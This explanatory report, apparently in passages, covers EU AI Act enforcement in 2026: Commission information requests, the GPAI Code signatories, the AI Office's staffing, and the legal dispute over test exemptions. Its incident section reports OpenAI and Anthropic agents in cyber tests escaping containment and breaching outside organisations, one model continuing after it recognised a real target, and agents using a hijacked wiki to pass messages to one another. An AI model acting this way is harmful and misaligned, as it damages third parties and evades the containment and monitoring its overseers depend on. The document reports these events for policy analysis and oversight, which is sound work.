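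Press reports give several later dates because the Commission announced the letters in stages, but all the dates are consistent with a single round of letters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman said the same day that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission repeated the figure on 1 September, when many newspapers first covered the story, including The Star in *EU questions dozens of companies using new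 AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

The number of requests is unclear. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but gives no figure for the questions about safety. Borak and The Star use "more than 30" for all the requests together. Both could be right, because Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission may therefore have sent just over 30 letters, most of them about copyright and training data, with further questions for the few companies with the most advanced models. This is an inference, because the Commission has not published the letters.

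### Safety and security at the most advanced developers

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, and described what the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, and the buildings and equipment that house them, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside the company;
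- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Virkkunen's mention of theft by AI presumably refers to an AI system, perhaps the model itself, copying the weights to a computer outside the developer's control.

Some questions go beyond explicit legal duties. Article 55 requires developers to protect and test their models, but it does not mention outside evaluators. A developer that uses only its own staff for testing has not necessarily broken the law, though it would have to show that its testing is good enough.

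AFP and Borak connect the letters with the security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. The timing makes some connection likely, at least for the safety questions. But the questions Virkkunen described are about a company's general practices and would make sense without any incident. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic separately about the incidents in the autumn.

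### Copyright policies and training summaries

The second line of inquiry covers more companies because every GPAI provider, not only those with the most advanced models, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Euractiv had previously found that many developers had published few or no details about their training data. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

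Some reports describe the second strand more broadly. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a statement by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, reported by the news agency Agence Europe, that this strand concerned "copyright and transparency issues". *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, mentions the labelling of AI-generated content in the same context. However, labelling is a duty under Article 50 and concerns AI systems, so in requests to model providers "transparency" more probably means documentation and the training summary.

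The Commission needed formal requests to learn why some developers had not published a summary of their training data, since anyone can check which summaries are missing. Some explanations could be valid. A company that released its only model in March 2025 could reply that models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Another might reply that its model is too specialised to count as general-purpose. A company that released a large language model in spring 2026 would find it much harder to explain why it still has no summary.

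Where a summary exists, the Commission must judge whether it is "sufficiently detailed", as Article 53 requires. If a summary said only that the developer used "publicly available data", a newspaper or novelist could hardly tell whether their work was used in training. But the Act requires only a summary, not a list of every work.

The Commission's inquiry also cannot settle whether a developer infringed anyone's copyright. The AI Act requires a copyright policy and a summary of training content, but courts decide under copyright law whether a developer was allowed to copy a particular book. Rightsholders may still benefit if the letters lead to better summaries, which could help them identify whom to sue or ask for a licence.

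### Who received a letter, and what they answered

The Commission did not name the recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says the Commission withheld the list because these were only simple requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately.

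Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has said that it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not whether either received a formal request in August. Quite possibly neither did, even though their incidents dominated the news coverage of the letters.

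This differed from what outsiders had recommended. Christoph wanted routine requests to all signatories of the GPAI Code. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, argued that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission began instead with the companies it knew least about. That is a sensible way to fill gaps in its knowledge, and letters take little effort. But the companies with the most powerful models may have faced only informal questions, whose answers leave less of a formal record and do not carry the same risk of a fine.

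Each request must set a deadline, but neither the deadlines in the August letters nor the replies appear to be public. On 2 December, Mätzler drew lessons from how providers had handled the requests, which suggests that at least some had answered by then.

### What signing the GPAI Code changes

Companies that sign the GPAI Code of Practice have the same legal duties as those that do not, but they use the Code to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and are meant for all GPAI providers. Its third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and matters mainly to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

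Suppose the Commission asks two developers, only one of which has signed the Code, how they respect copyright. The signatory can show that it has carried out the measures in the Code's copyright chapter. The other must describe its own policy and explain why this satisfies the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that it compare its measures with the Code's. The FAQ also says that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The AI Office may also want more detail from them, for instance about changes they make to a model after release.

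Signing the Code also makes informal contact easier. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The Commission also says that most developers of the most advanced models, with whom it already holds technical dialogues, have signed. It sent the August letters mainly to companies it had no such contact with, so signatories were probably less likely to receive one.

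Signatories could still receive a request, because a company can sign the Code and then fail to follow it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, also notes that the training summary has its own template, separate from the Code. A signatory that had not published a summary would have fit Virkkunen's description of the companies the Commission wrote to.

When the Code was new, the Commission said that it would not necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not carry out all of them immediately. It would assume good faith and help them comply. More than a year later, a signatory that has still not started would struggle to rely on that assurance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. That is plausible, since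 the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but nobody can say how large the reduction would be until the Commission has fined someone.

### The signatories, xAI and Meta

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. Six are large American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European signatories. The other thirteen are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only.

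The list of signatories had become slightly shorter by September 2026. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025. Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but not in September. The Commission does not explain the changes on its page, and signatories may withdraw at any time. All the large American companies that signed at the start were still listed in September. As of early December, no large developer appears to have publicly joined or left since then.

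xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, announced its partial signature in July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. If the Commission sent xAI both sets of questions, the company could rely on the Code for its answers about safety but not for those about copyright.

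Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Soares reports that Meta had still not signed a year later. Meta's models are subject to the same duties whether or not it signs. If Kaplan is right that the Code demands more than the law, Meta may do less than the signatories and still comply. But it then has to explain to the AI Office why its own measures are enough, which also creates uncertainty.

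According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could say no. The prospect of closer supervision can fairly be called pressure, but the Commission also has a practical reason to ask more questions of companies that have told it less.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article, and no Chinese developer of that size was on the September list. The Act still applies to them if they place their models on the EU market. The spokesman's reference to companies in Asia shows that the Commission wrote to some developers there, but he did not name the countries. A Chinese developer with no published summary and no contact with the AI Office would have fitted the Commission's criteria well, but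 it is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer received a letter.

Several of these companies and some European signatories, including Mistral, publish the weights of their models. The Act's exemptions for open models do not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, so the second line of inquiry could include open-weight developers too. A developer based outside the EU may have no representative there, so the Commission would have to write directly to its headquarters. If the developer does not reply, a fine could be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, and copies of the model would remain available.

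### What a simple request can establish

The heading on the letters is slightly puzzling, because the AI Act has no voluntary "simple request" for model providers. Cornelißen identifies the letters as requests under Article 91, which a provider risks a fine for ignoring. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure in which the Commission would send a second request, and the company would risk a fine only if it failed to answer that one.

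The Commission may have chosen to give providers a second chance that the Act does not require. A company that ignored the first letter could argue that it was not negligent because it took the heading to mean that an answer was optional. That argument might work once, but it would not help a company that answered and got the facts wrong, since a misleading reply can itself lead to a fine.

The Commission can learn from the replies which models a company considers general-purpose, when it placed them on the market, whether it has a copyright policy and what security measures it says it has taken. It can also hold the company to those statements later. But a written reply is weak evidence that a measure works. If a developer writes that only a few employees can copy its model's weights, the Commission would need access records or its own tests to find out whether that is true.

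AFP calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and they are not findings that anyone broke the law. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* calls them the Commission's first "inspections" in its headline, which is misleading because the Commission only asked questions. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported on 28 August that the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct, which is consistent with the letters having been sent four days earlier.

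In an open letter in November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up the requests with its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also argues that the strictest duties depend too heavily on what providers declare about themselves. The organisations want the EU to be able to check such claims independently, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests.

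## The OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents

The Commission's first formal proceedings against model providers may concern security tests that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Each company was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when AI agents (models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) got into the systems of outside organisations. By early December the Commission had questioned both companies but had not opened proceedings. It is uncertain whether it could fine them for the incidents, because the AI Act exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before releasing a model.

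### What happened at the two companies

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have had no open internet access, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models reached the internet anyway and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

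OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The intrusion into Hugging Face began around 10 July, and the agents obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The main attacker was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, repeated part of the attack and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

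According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. One OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI says that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its wider implications, and that cybersecurity tests then resumed.

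The July announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluation company. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

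Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, but it could not reach the third. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It points out that its models used a connection that was open by mistake, while OpenAI's models broke through a barrier. This difference matters for safety research but probably less for the AI Act, because providers can also be expected to assess the risk of poor containment.

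The five models differ in a way that matters more for the legal dispute:

| Model | Part in the incidents | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Main attacker of Hugging Face | Unreleased and never meant for release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated part of the attack and copied private data | Apparently released, since OpenAI contrasts it with the "pre-release" model |
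| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached one organisation, and continued after recognising that the target was real | Not stated for the dates of the tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reached a security company | Not stated for the date of the test |
| Anthropic's internal test model | Reached one company, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real | Unreleased |

### What the companies reported, and when

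A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Informing the Commission is not necessarily the same as filing a report under the Act.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Under the GPAI Code of Practice, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

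OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and went public the next day. If it told the Commission before going public, as the official said, it was well within the five days. For Anthropic, five days from 24 July ended on 29 July, a day before it published its account, so its compliance with the Code would depend on when it contacted the Commission.

It is also debatable whether these were "serious incidents" in the legal sense. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to:

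- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in is not on this list. It could still qualify if the damage to the victim's systems amounted to serious harm to property, or if the models obtained personal data in breach of EU data protection law. The Commission's 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is only partly helpful because it covers high-risk systems, which have a separate reporting duty. The definition refers to an AI *system*, but this is probably not an obstacle, because the Commission says in its online answers about the Act that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and also count as an AI system.

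OpenAI did file an incident report about a different case. Its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and published about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later, according to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, would not say when it arrived. The date could matter because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything in public.

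The wiki case also shows two weaknesses in the reporting rules. First, although a model had behaved in a way nobody intended, none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage. Second, a company can promptly report only what it has noticed, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the activity. The three organisations in Anthropic's case might never have learned of the intrusions if OpenAI had not gone public first.

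### From the September warning to the December report

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, the day researchers published details of another attack by OpenAI's agents, this one in May on the software repository RubyGems. Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously spoken of recalls in connection with specific incidents. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

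On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned loss-of-control incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The experts warned that leading developers had inadequate security practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

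Five days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. She did not name any companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified the two companies the same day. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

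In November the Commission asked for more information, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, which quotes a Commission spokesperson. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

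These questions were more specific than the security questions the Commission had asked developers in August. The number of incidents shows whether a company had an isolated accident or a recurring problem, and their effects in the EU are relevant to whether the Act applies. The Commission would need both for a formal case.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could open proceedings in December, but that the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The Commission had not yet taken the first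 formal step in the procedure for fines, though some headlines since October have called the matter an investigation, which is correct in the everyday sense.

### The case for exempting the tests

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, is the most prominent critic of the Commission's position. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Neither company appears to have made its own legal argument in public, but they could draw several from the text of the Act.

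They could begin with the Act's scope. Under Article 2(1), the rules for models apply to companies that place GPAI models on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as making a model available there for the first time, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its internal research model to anyone, so on the ordinary meaning of these words, the Act does not cover that model and OpenAI would not need an exemption.

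If it did need one, it could rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before release. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting duty for these reasons. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that aviation has closed a similar gap, since independent accident investigators also examine test flights.

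Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption is less useful to the companies because a commercial developer normally also wants to learn how to build better products, whereas a university model built to study language learning would easily qualify. The companies may not need it, though, because Recital 25, which explains both provisions, says that the Act should not apply to product-oriented testing before release either.

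Scannell's argument is therefore strong for a model that has never been released, but weaker for one that customers in the EU could already use when the test took place, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches the market. Küsters writes about an unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack.

### The case for duties over a model's whole life

The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would add little if the Act did not cover anything that happens before release.

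The recitals support this reading. Recital 114 calls for model evaluations, "in particular" before the first release, and for measures throughout a model's life. Recital 115 says that a provider should report a serious incident if the "development or use" of its model causes one, and the Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. Recital 110 says that systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's life, and it lists problems of human control and offensive cyber capabilities among these risks.

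The safety and security chapter of the GPAI Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, goes further than the Act. It says providers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Under Measures 1.2 and 4.2, signatories also agree to proceed with developing or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable. The chapter cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover, but either company would find it awkward to argue that nobody expected it to manage risks during testing.

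The companies could accept all of this but argue that it does not apply to their internal models. On their reading, a provider must manage risks during development if it later sells the model in the EU, and the Commission can then examine what the provider did before release. If a company never releases the model, it never becomes the model's provider and has no duties for it. This reading gives both Article 55 and Article 2(8) a purpose, and it is probably the most natural way to read them together. Its drawback is that a company would have fewer duties for its most dangerous model if it kept that model in-house.

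That problem explains much of the interest in "internal deployment", where a company uses a model in its own work without selling it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act can cover this unless the sole purpose is scientific research. Pistillo, who works for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, accepts that research and testing *before* internal deployment arguably remain outside the Act. To use his argument here, the Commission would have to show that the companies had used the models for real work as well as testing them.

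It would also have to deal with the Act's different wording for systems and models. Article 2(1) covers companies that put an AI system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. Either rule would be hard to apply to a company that ran an internal model only on servers in the United States.

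Recital 97 offers a possible way around this. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its 2025 guidelines for GPAI providers, the Commission inferred that a model is on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

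This is probably what the Commission had in mind when it told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic "might constitute market placement". It said it would assess each incident separately. The argument that testing is essential to a product is too broad, because every developer tests its products and the exemption in Article 2(8) would then cover almost nothing. The argument about people's rights is stronger if the models obtained personal data from the EU. Even then, a model's legal status would depend on what data it happened to obtain after an accident, and a recital cannot override the articles it explains.

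### Whether an escape changes the model's status

The Commission has a simpler argument. An official told Euronews, on condition of anonymity, that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

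Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Scannell replied in Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape during development meant the company had put it into service.

The comparison with a virus is persuasive as policy. The exemption exists so that the Act does not burden experiments that affect nobody else, and an attack on another company is not such an experiment. But this rule is hard to find in the text. An agent that breaks into a server is not a product that its developer is supplying "in the course of a commercial activity", since the developer did not want it to leave and the victim did not ask for it.

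The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model attacks real companies. However, Article 3 defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to test their models in a simulation. Anthropic's environment was connected to the internet throughout, which makes the Commission's argument slightly stronger in that case, but the company did not know about the connection.

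Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that a promise to look at each case was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the EU would need to amend the Act if the exemption really covers models that break out of their tests. Küsters suggests a smaller remedy, saying the Commission could explain, in the Code or new guidance, how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release.

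### The facts that would decide a case

The companies' obligations depend mostly on whether they had already put the models on the EU market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in early July, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the model's risks at that time, including the risks of testing it with weaker safeguards. The same applies to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic had released them there before those runs. In September, according to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

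OpenAI might argue that it tested a different version from the one it sold, because it had reduced the tested model's tendency to refuse cyber tasks. That argument would be hard to sustain under the Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers, which treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. It would be even harder for Anthropic, which says its models had their normal safety training and lacked only the additional filters and monitoring it uses for customers.

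The same guidelines could bring OpenAI's internal research model under the AI Act. They say that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the initial stage of training, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. If OpenAI trained its research model and a commercial model from the same run, they would be one model in the Commission's view. The research version would then not count as a separate, unreleased product if the commercial version was on sale in the EU. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether the two share a pre-training run. A court could also reject the guidelines, since they do not bind it.

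Effects in the EU also matter as evidence of systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by its significant impact on the EU market. An attack that harmed only an American company would be weaker evidence. Hugging Face operates globally, and Euronews reports that the incident affected customers in the EU. Cornelißen links the wiki to Graz, in Austria. Anthropic has not named its three organisations. But harm in the EU does not by itself show that a model was on the EU market, and the Commission tends to conflate the two questions in its public statements.

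The dates could be a serious problem for the Commission, because the attacks took place between April and July, before it could fine anyone for breaching Article 55. The companies could argue that its fining power does not cover conduct that ended before 2 August. The Commission would have a better case against failures that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a company did not correct. The wiki report may also be relevant, because if OpenAI's leadership learned of the incident in August and waited too long to report it, the delay fell within the period in which fines are possible.

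The Commission would also have to show that a company acted at least negligently. OpenAI's decision to let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June would be important evidence, as would what its staff had seen in May. Anthropic says it had no comparable warning, but it acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

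The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be a more promising case than one about the attacks themselves, because the Commission would not have to decide whether an escaped prototype is "on the market". It could ask whether each company had properly assessed the risks of models it was already selling, including the risk that such a model would attack outsiders during a test.

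Whatever the outcome of this dispute, the Commission can request information about how both companies manage the risks of the other models they sell in the EU. An incomplete or misleading reply this autumn could lead to a fine even if a court later decided that the tests were exempt.

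## Whether the AI Office can test models and enforce the rules

The AI Office is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also supervises every other model provider in the EU. Three days before enforcement began, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. These two teams do most of the enforcement work, so about half of the Office's staff mainly do other things.

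Other published counts differ slightly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 people for the two teams together. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the safety team had more than 40 members, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, about the size of either team alone.

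The AI Omnibus also made the Office responsible for some AI systems, and Christoph had warned in May that these extra tasks would worsen the staff shortage.

### What became of the 38 extra posts

Before the Omnibus became law, the Commission planned to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By July 2026 it was proposing 38 additional employees in the EU's 2027 budget. It linked both requests to new tasks, so fewer of the recruits would be left to strengthen the AI Office's supervision of models.

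The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants, estimates about 40 openings across 2027, subject to the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. Fortune (2026) was therefore premature in reporting on 31 July that the EU was already expanding the Office by 38 people.

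The member states first responded to the Commission's draft budget in the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). They proposed cutting about €1 billion, including €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. They also expected staffing in the EU institutions to remain stable. The explanatory text does not single out the AI Office, but 38 new posts fit poorly with that expectation.

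The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 11 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). The Parliament gave its final approval later that month by 406 votes to 184, as The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reported. The negotiators reversed at least some of the Council's cuts. The Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) shows that they restored €12.3 million for managing Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

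As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced whether it will get the 38 posts. The posts are too small a share of the budget for the totals to show whether they were funded. If each cost €100,000 a year, they would add up to €3.8 million, in a budget with €199.7 billion of commitments. Even if the money is there, the new staff will arrive during 2027, too late to help the Commission decide whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter.

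### Hiring people who can test models

The Commission is looking for technology specialists, as well as lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The specialists would develop tests and benchmarks, evaluate models, investigate possible infringements and follow new risks. The Commission lists ten kinds of specialist it would like to hire, including people who know how to protect model weights, bypass a model's safeguards, assess how useful it would be to cyberattackers, or analyse the chips and data centres behind it.

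The AI Office's employment terms may put some experts off. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes British and American experts who do not also hold an EU nationality, and they must pass one of the EU's standard selection tests. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years at most. A one-year contract is a weak offer to someone with a secure job at an AI company, but some people will accept it because few other jobs come with a legal right to examine the most advanced models.

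In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. The British government also freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said this let it work like a start-up. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

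The gap in testing funds may be wider than these figures show, because the AI Office also writes guidelines, handles complaints and promotes the use of AI. But the Office has a legal advantage, because the Commission can order a provider to give it access to a model on the EU market, while the British institute depends on companies' cooperation.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the shortage of expertise especially severe for AI agents, the technology behind the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It adds that Brussels and the member states are building up their oversight at the same time and so compete for the same few experts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the GPAI Code also doubted whether the EU had enough resources to enforce it.

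### What one evaluation takes

Suppose the Commission evaluates a model from Halden, the fictional laboratory, to find out whether the model can break into a power company's network. The evaluators first have to turn that question into tasks with clear results, such as finding a flaw in a particular program, obtaining a password or taking control of a simulated server. They also need to decide in advance which results would be serious enough to justify an order. Otherwise Halden could later say the Commission chose its standard to fit the results.

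The evaluators then need access to a version of the model that does not refuse their requests, so that they can measure its skills as well as its safeguards.

The AI Office and its contractors also need a secure place to run the tests. If either misjudged a model's internet access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, the AI Office could be responsible for an attack on an outside company. Someone therefore has to check the connections beforehand and watch the tests as they run.

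The evaluators have to get the best performance they can out of the model. An agent with suitable software tools, clear instructions and several attempts may succeed where the same model fails on its first try. Halden's engineers know the model far better than the evaluators do, so a poor result could mean either that the model is harmless or that the Commission used it badly. Cybersecurity specialists also have to judge whether success in a simulation would carry over to a real network, and lawyers have to turn the results into evidence a court would accept.

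The cost of testing a model varies greatly. Suppose evaluators set 100 tasks and have the model try each one 20 times with safeguards and 20 times without. At €25 a run, the computing for these 4,000 runs would cost €100,000. If eight people spent three months preparing, running and analysing the tests, their work would cost another €200,000, assuming €100,000 per person a year.

On these assumptions, a shortage of staff would limit the AI Office's testing more than a shortage of computing power. If half of the safety team's 38 members could work on evaluations full-time, they would complete about nine a year. That is enough to test one model from each of the best-known developers, but not every new model. A three-month evaluation may also end after the provider has moved its customers to a newer model. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and ENISA was examining GPT-6 Astra by September.

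### The Scientific Panel and other outside help

The Scientific Panel can help the Office with some of this work. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair.

The panel's sixty experts outnumber the whole safety team, but they are advisers, not additional full-time evaluators. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that national authorities can also ask for the panel's support. The panel is probably most useful for deciding what to test and whether a result is convincing, while the Office's own staff or contractors will do the long work of preparing and running the tests.

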